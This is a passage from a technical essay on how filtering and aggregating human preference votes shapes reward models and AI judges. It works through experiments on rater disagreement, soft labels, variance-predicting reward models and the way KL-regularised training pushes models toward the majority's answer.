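Pitis and colleagues derive a limit on how wrong a reward model can be when it assumes the wrong reader. Let Δ be the list's true advantage over the sentences, and let Δ̂ be the model's estimate of it. If c is the actual reader and ĉ is the reader the model assumes, then

|Δ_c − Δ̂_ĉ| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|.

The first term on the right is the model's error when it is given the correct reader. The second is how much its estimate changes when it uses the wrong reader instead. Suppose the list's true advantage for a voice listener is −2. The model would estimate −1.8 if the input mentioned the voice assistant, but without that information it defaults to a chat user and estimates 1.5. The two terms are 0.2 and 3.3, so nearly all of the error comes from using the wrong reader. More votes from people picturing a chat window would not reduce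 that error.

Their five invented users help show a default reader in practice. Without a user profile, the reward model matched one user's choices 78% of the time and another's only 31%. A rate so far below 50% means the model's default preferences ran against the second user's. When the model had the users' true profiles, it matched their choices between 67% and 92% of the time.

Some reward models applied much the same standard of quality even when instructed to reverse it. UltraRM agreed with Arena users' choices 77% of the time, and still agreed 72% of the time when an added instruction said that bad answers should get higher ratings. Under the same instruction, GPT-4 Turbo's agreement fell from 72% to 39%. Training on examples with context helped, as agreement fell from 77% to 52% for a smaller reward model that Pitis and colleagues trained this way. These models all date from 2024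 or earlier.

Finished chatbots may also have a default reader. Malaviya and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how well GPT-4o's ordinary answers suited different users. The answers suited people with a basic understanding of the topic better than they suited experts. They also appeared to suit Western, better-off, and young or middle-aged users best. People's own ratings correlated moderately with Gemini's on age (0.65) and culture (0.53) but weakly on income (0.28), so the finding on income is doubtful.

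These experiments are consistent with the argument, but none tests whether filtering created the default reader. Zhang and colleagues' earlier results suggest that filtering is not the only cause, because reward models that give each answer a single score could not pick out disputed pairs even after training on every vote.

### AI judges on contested pairs

AI judges now supply many of the labels that people used to. If they declared a tie wherever people were divided, they would avoid adding a confident label. Zhang and colleagues tested whether an AI judge does this, using the judging prompt from Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark. The table shows how often the judge named a winner.

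| Type of pair | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raters agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Most raters saw a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Raters disagreed about which was better | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Raters had strong preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge declared more ties where people saw ties, so it could recognise similar answers. But it treated strongly divided pairs the same way as agreed ones. The winner it names can still be the majority's choice, since three of MultiPref's four raters may have preferred that answer. However, a developer who uses the verdict as a label cannot tell whether the raters agreed.

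AI judges also favoured answers that covered several readings of an unclear request over answers that asked the user to clarify. The average scores were 8.48 and 6.94 on a 10-point scale. In WildBench, another chatbot benchmark, Zhang and colleagues found six contested requests to which a model had replied with a question, and that reply lost in five. Part of the reason may be that the judge scores a single reply, while the benefit of a clarifying question appears only in the next one.

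Newer judge models can decline to pick a winner when told to. Pan and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol pairs of answers in which each was better on some criteria, for example one more complete and the other more concise. When the instructions said to name no winner in such cases, it named none in any of 400 judgments. When the instructions listed the criteria without saying how to weigh them, it named a winner 44% of the time. In two-thirds of those verdicts, it did not state the assumption behind its choice, such as that the reader prefers completeness to concision.

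The explicit rule works only if the judge detects the conflict. On 23 MultiPref pairs where all four raters saw the same conflict between criteria, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgments because it rated one answer at least as good on every criterion. Six open-weight models, running without step-by-step reasoning, broke the rule outright on 9% to 81% of conflicts. Whenever one of them chose the same answer in both presentation orders, it chose the one that won on more criteria. In effect, these models applied a majority vote across the criteria, which the instructions had forbidden.

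*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) offers more encouraging evidence. When models could answer "Unknown/Hard to Say" to questions about court opinions, they hesitated more on questions that divided the human annotators. Court opinions are very different from chatbot answers, but the result suggests that having a way to abstain matters for AI judges as well as for people.

Choosing an AI judge can also mean choosing an assumed user. Cao and colleagues had 21 models judge 50,013 pairs. For one pair of home-workout plans, 19 of the judges agreed on which plan was more specific but split 8 to 11 on which they preferred. The judges also differed consistently in how they weighted qualities. Gemma 4 31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and Gemma 3 27B put empathy above correctness. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026)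 reports that Reddit users tended to give high ratings to answers that pointed to outside resources, while GPT-5.1 strongly disfavoured such answers.

Pooling several AI judges may not balance out such tastes. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, a majority vote of eight judges predicted human choices less well than one small model trained on human preferences. Newer models do not necessarily help either. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on descriptions of code and on code readability, and found no consistent gain over the older judges from the original studies.

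Comparisons on contested items need care, however. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 ratings per answer and found that reward models and AI judges tracked average human ratings less closely where people disagreed. Some of that drop may occur simply because answers that divide people tend to have middling averages, which leaves less variation to track. In related work, He et al. found that selecting items by human disagreement can make even a human judge appear to outperform the other raters.

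### When one default is enough

If most people who ask about kettles are reading a chat window, the list is a good default for a model that knows nothing about the user. This justifies a single default only if the readers that raters imagine match the real ones. A developer can make sure they do by counting how many requests arrive through chat, voice and other programs, telling raters which setting to judge for, and weighting their votes by each setting's share of requests. The default is also no longer justified once the model is told that its answer will be read aloud.

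Users can also ask for something else, and asking seems to work. When Itzhak and colleagues rewrote the programming problems to describe the user's situation and wishes, GPT-5.1's share of wins over GPT-OSS-20B rose from 3% to 77% for the beginner. With neutral rewording, it was 6%. AI judges chose the winners, and the human check on the rewritten problems was inconclusive.

Malaviya and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an older model, adapted unevenly even when the prompt stated what the user wanted, with some of the largest differences over length and level of detail. Newer models probably do better. The objection is strong for voice assistants and plain-text programs, because the company that builds the product can send a standing instruction with every request. It is weaker for a specialist who has to correct the model each time it gives a beginner's explanation, or for a newcomer who doesn't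 know that a simpler answer is available.

### Other sources of a house style

Raters can choose only between the answers they see. If both kettle answers are lists, a list wins no matter which reader the raters imagine. Developers often sample answers from models shaped by earlier labels, so a style can persist without any new preference for it. Default styles do differ, even between models from the same company. Of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B, one gives terse answers where the other gives lecturing ones.

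People may also like structure and detail, in which case a house style would appear even if developers kept every vote and told raters who would read the answers. But this preference is not uniform. Cao and colleagues found that the more verbose answer tended to be preferred in one dataset, Nectar, and rejected in another, PPE Best-of-K.

AI judges could spread one model's style to others. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* finds that GPT-5.1 chose answers from OpenAI models 12 percentage points more often than people did. A model trained on such verdicts may learn the style of OpenAI's models as well as the judge's assessment of quality.

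Shared training material is another possible explanation. *Artificial Hivemind* reports that when 25 models wrote metaphors about time, their answers formed two main clusters, one around rivers and one around weavers. The paper suggests that shared data or training on other models' output may be the cause, but leaves the question open. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute the two-cluster finding. They also argue that much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same request, though some remains after they account for this. Both papers focus more on what models write than on how they format it.

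An experiment could separate some of these explanations. Four groups of raters would judge the same pairs of answers, one written as a list and the other in plain sentences. Three groups would be told where the answer will appear: in a chat window, through a voice assistant, or in a plain-text program. The fourth would see only the request. If every group chose lists, a general liking for structure would be the likelier cause. If only the chat group and the uninformed group did, the uninformed raters were probably picturing a chat window. Comparing a reward model trained on all of the fourth group's votes with one trained only on the votes that survive filtering would then show how much the filters add to any preference for lists.

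## What models gain and lose when disagreement is kept

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared several of these practices in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They processed one set of ratings in five ways and trained seven language models on each version.

The ratings came from 1,095 people in the US and Germany. Each person read five answers to gender-related requests and rated, on a five-point scale, how strongly they agreed that each was toxic. They also rated four other qualities, such as helpfulness. About three people rated each of the 1,761 answers, and they gave different ratings to the same answer about 85% of the time. Ali and colleagues then trained the models with DPO and used GPT-4o-mini to score the toxicity of their new answers from 0 to 1.

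| What the training data kept | Amount of data | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Every rating | 5,475 ratings | 0.242 |
| The average rating | 1,761 labels | 0.229 |
| The most common rating (majority vote) | 1,761 labels | 0.158 |
| One random rater's rating | 1,761 labels | 0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | about 260 labels | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues report that keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did, and conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal. But the training sets differed greatly in size. The set limited to unanimous ratings had about a twentieth as much data as the full set, so its poor result may have little to do with unanimity. Training on 260 randomly chosen labels, the same number as in the unanimous set, would have shown how much of the poor result came from size alone.

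The three sets of 1,761 labels allow a fairer comparison. Choosing one random rater per answer worked no better than majority voting, even though it keeps minority opinions in the data at about their original rate. Averaging hides disagreement by reducing each answer's ratings to a single number, but it worked almost as well as keeping every rating.

A likely explanation is that averaging uses all three ratings, while majority voting often used only one. If three people rate an answer 1, 3 and 4, no rating is the most common, and Ali and colleagues broke such ties at random. Their results are therefore better evidence for using every rating than for preserving disagreement. Majority voting might do better when three raters each have to choose between two options, because at least two of them will always agree.

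The experiment counted any fall in toxicity as an improvement, whatever the raters had disagreed about. It did not test formatting or length. The use of lists can't be scored the same way as toxicity, because some users want more lists and others want fewer.

In a second comparison, Ali and colleagues kept all the raters but simplified the scale. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with five points, by 0.225 with three, and by 0.198 with only "agree" and "disagree". Discarding neutral ratings and the strength of opinions thus seems to have made the drop in toxicity smaller, although the two-point version also had less data because it left out the neutral ratings.

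Ali and colleagues kept disagreement among raters but excluded about 25% of the people they recruited, for failing attention checks, finishing too quickly or giving the same rating to everything. None of these criteria depended on whether a person's opinions matched the consensus.

The side effects on general knowledge followed no clear pattern. Training on unanimous labels lowered one 14-billion-parameter model's score by 5.5 percentage points on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a test of academic subjects. The same training lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's score by only 0.2 points, while training on majority labels lowered it by 2.4 points.

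### The evidence for filtering

NVIDIA's researchers credit cleaner data for much of HelpSteer2's advantage over the original HelpSteer, but the requests and answers had changed too. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) offers stronger evidence because it compares curated and uncurated versions of the same collection. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the starting data did not improve the reward model, while adding curated pairs improved it steadily. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with about 290,000 curated pairs beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

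Most of this gain probably came from correcting mistakes. The average benchmark score rose by 0.4 points when people curated the data by reading only the conversation and the two answers, and by 3.2 points when they also had notes on what a good answer needed and could check claims with search engines and AI tools. Liu and colleagues classed about three-quarters of the pairs as objective, and most of the collection consisted of requests for information or programming help. Some discarded pairs became useful once the researchers swapped the winner and the loser, which is what we would expect if the original labels were wrong.

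The paper's appendix mentions early experiments that are more relevant to legitimate disagreement. Liu and colleagues mixed pairs that expressed opposite preferences, and the reward models tended to rely on misleading cues such as "pure text format". If half the labels favour detailed answers and half favour short ones, the amount of detail no longer predicts which answer wins. If plain text happens to win slightly more often, formatting may become the best remaining predictor, so keeping the disagreement could teach the reward model to favour plain text.

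The researchers call these findings "under-studied" and left them out of the main paper, so the drawback they suggest is not yet established and needs a proper test. They also report that they could avoid the problem by writing down what each preference was for, which would keep both sides of a disagreement and give the model the reason they differ.

In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested filtering on its own. They develop the models behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Three annotators judged which of two replies was more engaging, and the researchers trained reward models on three versions of the votes. They tested each model on pairs with a unanimous winner and on pairs labelled with the vote of one randomly chosen annotator. The table gives the results for models that score each reply separately.

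| Training data | Accuracy on unanimous pairs | Accuracy on single random votes |
|---|---|---|
| None of these votes | 66.8% | 59.0% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 70.9% | 59.0% |
| Every vote | 70.6% | 58.9% |
| One random vote per pair | 71.0% | 60.2% |

The three versions did about equally well, as they did for models that read both replies together. Neither filtering nor keeping the dissenting votes brought a clear benefit. The unanimous set had fewer pairs, so each pair may have been more useful for training. But the developer had to pay for three votes on every pair to find the unanimous ones. One random vote per pair worked about as well, so a developer could spend the same money on single votes for three times as many pairs.

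Nie and colleagues attribute the low accuracy on single votes to noise in the labels. Lasting differences in taste would also lower accuracy, since a model that ranks two replies the same way for everyone mispredicts the votes on one side of every split. The researchers also caution that factual tasks may need stricter agreement than judgments of what is engaging.

### Whether benchmarks can detect the loss

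Liu and colleagues suspect that clean data helps on benchmarks partly because the benchmarks contain pairs with an obvious winner. Such benchmarks test whether a reward model recognises bad answers, but they cannot measure how it handles pairs on which people split 60 to 40, because they contain none.

Accuracy alone cannot show how well a model predicts disagreement, even on a test that includes disputed pairs. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B. One model predicts 60% and another predicts 95%. Both pick A, so both match 60% of the votes. The Brier score distinguishes them by averaging the squared difference between the predicted probability of A and each actual vote, counted as 1 for A and 0 for B. Lower scores are better. The first model scores 0.24 and the second 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 a model would score by always predicting 50%.

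*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* compares ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models trained on vote shares (soft labels) with ones trained on majority labels. The paper evaluates both on RewardBench and on votes from Arena users.

| Training data | RewardBench accuracy | Accuracy on Arena votes | Brier score on Arena votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, soft labels | 71.7% | 59.3% | 0.236 |
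| MultiPref, majority labels | 75.9% | 57.1% | 0.295 |
| HelpSteer3, soft labels | 79.4% | 60.9% | 0.267 |
| HelpSteer3, majority labels | 77.7% | 60.3% | 0.285 |

With MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels scored higher on RewardBench than the one trained on soft labels. But it predicted real users' votes on Arena less accurately, and its probabilities were worse than a constant guess of 50%. Soft labels also did better with HelpSteer3, but their advantage on the Arena votes was smaller, as one would expect, because NVIDIA had removed most of the split votes before releasing the data. These results come from one small base model, and the RewardBench results were inconsistent, with soft labels scoring higher on HelpSteer3.

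Zhang et al. and Nie et al. both recommend testing on pairs where people agree. This is good advice for finding mistakes, because a disputed pair has no wrong answer. A developer who also wants to know what happens to minority preferences needs a second test that compares the model's probabilities with the actual split of votes on disputed pairs, using several votes per pair.

Developers can also look for a house style directly. Nie and colleagues compare winning and losing replies on features such as length, formatting and emoji use. They then check the language model's own replies for the same features after each stage of training.

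The twelfth version of their model shows that a higher reward does not guarantee more use. On requests from users, their reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, yet a measure of how much people used the characters fell by 2.9%. The model had also begun to use many more emojis, and the team changed its guidelines and data to reduce them. Emojis may not have caused the fall, since use of the eleventh version had risen sharply despite a similar increase in emojis.

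### Reward models that predict a spread

An ordinary reward model cannot distinguish divided raters from indifferent ones, because in both cases it can only give the two answers similar scores. Zhang and colleagues instead trained a model to predict both the average reward people would give each answer (μ) and the standard deviation (σ), which measures how widely their rewards vary.

The difference between the rewards of answers A and B then follows a bell curve with

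mean = μ_A − μ_B,
standard deviation = √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B).

The correlation ρ (rho) reflects the fact that someone who likes one of two similar answers will probably like the other. During training, the researchers set it according to the share of raters who declared a tie. They counted a difference of less than 0.5 in either direction as a tie, from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong one. The area under each part of the curve is the predicted share of that kind of vote, and training brings these shares closer to the actual votes.

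Suppose the long and short necklace answers have the same average reward, and ρ is 0. If σ is 1.5 for both, the model predicts that 24% of people will strongly prefer the long answer, 24% will strongly prefer the short one, and 19% will see a tie. If σ is 0.3 for both, it predicts that 76% will see a tie and almost nobody will have a strong preference. Unlike the tie formulas that statisticians added to the Bradley-Terry model, this model can represent both a divided panel and an indifferent one.

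To find pairs with strong preferences on both sides, Zhang and colleagues calculate

|μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B),

where λ (lambda) is a weight they chose using separate data. A low result suggests a divided pair. With λ at 1, the divided necklace panel scores −3 and the indifferent one −0.6. The table compares this method with others. The detection columns give the AUROC for finding these pairs, so guessing gives 0.5.

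| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, combined labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Mean and spread, all votes | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Mean and spread, winners only | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Share of raters giving each score from 1 to 5 | | | 65.9% | 0.648 |

Predicting a spread improved detection without making the model worse at picking the preferred answer. The third row is an earlier method, from Siththaranjan and colleagues, that ignores ties and preference strength and treats the two rewards as independent. It was much less accurate, which suggests that ties and preference strength help a model learn how opinions vary. A pipeline that records only the winner of each vote loses that information.

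A detection score of 0.615 is still low. Annotators are divided on about 11% of MultiPref pairs, with strong preferences on both sides. If the method's scores for divided and other pairs follow bell curves of equal width, flagging the most suspicious fifth of the data would catch about a third of the divided pairs, and only about 17% of the flagged pairs would be divided. This might be good enough for deciding which pairs need more votes, but not which to delete.

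Zhang and colleagues also used the model in the last row to find divisive requests in WildBench. Of the 50 requests it rated most divisive, 21 were ones that some models complied with and others refused, and 8 were underspecified. The researchers did not read a random 50 for comparison, so it is hard to say how much better than chance the model did.

### Fixing the scale with anchors

Votes that record only a winner cannot fully determine the means and spreads, as *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves. If the rewards are independent, the probability that A wins is

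Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ (phi) is the area under a standard bell curve to the left of a value. Means of 2 and 1 with a standard deviation of 1 for each answer give A a 76% chance. So do means of 4 and 2 with standard deviations of 2. Doubling every number leaves all the predictions the same, so no quantity of such votes can show which version is right. Zhang and colleagues' fixed limits for slight and strong preferences avoid this problem, because doubling the numbers would change the predicted share of ties.

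The 2026 paper solves this problem with two extra labels for each answer, called anchors. One records whether the answer passes a low standard of quality, and the other records whether it passes a high one. The probabilities of passing the two standards are enough to solve for the answer's mean and standard deviation. Suppose the standards are −1 and 1. If an answer has an 84% chance of passing the low one and a 16% chance of passing the high one, its mean must be 0 and its standard deviation 1. If the chances are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0, but the standard deviation is 2.

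A reward model trained on MultiPref with anchors from the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 80.4% on RewardBench, compared with 71.7% for an ordinary model trained on soft labels. On Arena votes, it scored 58.2%, slightly below the ordinary model's 59.3%. With HelpSteer3 as the training data, the model with anchors scored higher on both tests, with 83.8% against 79.4% on RewardBench and 61.4% against 60.9% on Arena votes.

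The anchors came from AI judges or another reward model, not from people. Part of the gain may therefore come from a stronger model's knowledge. The anchors also contain no human disagreement, since each answer received only one verdict on each standard. Labels from several people per answer would better test whether the method captures how opinions vary.

A developer must still decide how to use a predicted spread. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* reports that subtracting a penalty for spread led a reward model to make better choices among several answers, though the judge was another reward model that gives each answer a single score. Such a penalty favours answers that nobody dislikes. If one answer has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, and a blander one has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, subtracting 0.67 standard deviations from each mean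 makes the blander answer win. Using predicted disagreement this way could therefore strengthen a model's house style.

### Why correct labels still give most users one answer

A perfectly learned 60–40 split still leads a language model to write the majority's answer 98% of the time when β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from its starting behaviour, is 0.1. The figure follows from what training maximises. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the model wrote A with probability q before training. Training chooses a new probability, p, that makes the following as large as possible:

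p × r_A + (1 − p) × r_B − β × [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))].

The first two terms are the average reward. The expression in square brackets is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model has moved. At the maximum, a small change in p makes no difference, so the slope is zero:

(r_A − r_B) − β × [ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(q/(1 − q))] = 0.

Rearranging gives

p/(1 − p) = q/(1 − q) × e^((r_A − r_B)/β).

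If a reward model correctly learns a 60–40 split in favor of response A, the reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or ln 1.5. If the model being trained starts out equally likely to write either response, its final odds of writing A are 1.5 to the power 1/β. When β is 0.1, those odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the model writes A 98.3% of the time. DPO has the same optimum, so skipping the reward model does not avoid the problem.

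| Labels for a 60–40 split | A's share, β = 1 | A's share, β = 0.2 | A's share, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every vote | 60% | 88% | 98.3% |
| Majority of three | 65% | 95% | 99.8% |
| Unanimous panels of three only | 77% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

At a β of 0.1, keeping every vote instead of only the majority's raises the minority answer's share from about 1 in 450 to 1 in 60, a change few of the people who want that answer would notice. Keeping every vote makes a larger difference when β is 1, but so strong a penalty also preserves mistakes. If 90% of raters prefer a correct answer to a wrong one, the model would still write the wrong one 10% of the time at a β of 1, but almost never at 0.1. No single setting of β can remove errors and keep minority tastes when both appear in the data as minority votes.

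These percentages indicate the direction of the effect but don't predict its size, because real models choose among a vast number of possible answers and training usually stops before reaching the optimum.

A developer could instead train the model to match the split in people's answers. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, did this with a small Llama model and multiple-choice questions from US opinion surveys. Training moved the model's probability for each option towards the share of people who had chosen it. On questions the model had not seen, the average distance between its answers and the public's fell from 0.22 to 0.13. A second model, trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, lost some of its creative ability.

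A model that gives answers in the same proportions as the public is useful for predicting a survey, but it is less useful to someone asking about a necklace, because varying the answer at random satisfies fewer people than always giving the majority's choice. To satisfy more people than the majority's choice does, the model needs information about who is asking.

### Conditioning on the user or the context

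Conditioning means giving the reward model and the language model information about the reader or the setting, so that the reward gap can vary between cases. Suppose 95% of people reading a chat window prefer the list about descaling a kettle, while 90% of people using a voice assistant prefer the plain sentences. If both models are given the setting, the gap is 2.9 in favour of the list for chat and 2.2 in favour of the sentences for voice. With a low β, the language model then writes lists for chat and sentences for voice nearly every time, which is what most people in each group want.

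Imperfect information about what each user wants can help if following it satisfies more users than the default does. In the necklace example, 60% of users want the long answer, so always writing it satisfies 60%. A clue to what each user wants, such as the length of that user's earlier messages, therefore helps only if it is right more than 60% of the time. If the clue is right 80% of the time for both groups, following it satisfies 80% of users. If it is right only 55% of the time, following it satisfies 55%, and the model would do better to always write the long answer.

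Raters' demographic groups often don't predict which side of a disagreement they will take. Ali and colleagues found that the odds of a man giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than a woman's. If half of women considered an answer toxic, about 45% of men would, so knowing a rater's gender would seldom reveal their view. Agreement within each group was also low, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.33 and 0.44.

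Training models separately on each group's ratings still had measurable effects. Models that Ali and colleagues trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini judged emotionally aware by about 5 percentage points. These are average differences between models. The experiment did not test whether women preferred the model trained on women's ratings, and a developer would need to know that before offering it to them.

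Giving reward models written context seems more promising. Nie and colleagues trained reward models that take a character's description and the earlier conversation as input along with each reply, so the same reply can score well for a sarcastic character and badly for a gentle one. Between the second and eighth versions, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%, according to an AI judge. Annotators had also marked such replies and rewritten some of them, so the reward models account for only part of the drop.

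Pitis and colleagues' results with user profiles, and Itzhak and colleagues' with requests that described a beginner, point the same way.

Adding context to a request can also hide an assumption about what the user wants. Liu and colleagues had language models describe, for each request, the qualities a user would want and how to judge the answers. Pairs that people curated with these notes produced a better reward model than pairs curated without them. But if a note says that someone asking about necklaces wants a thorough comparison, every rater who follows it will vote for the long answer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this approach may miss minority preferences, and suggest reward models that adapt to the person or the context.

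To train such a model, a developer could attach two notes to the necklace pair, one describing a reader who wants the options laid out and one describing a reader in a hurry, and collect votes under each. The pair would then have two valid labels with opposite winners.
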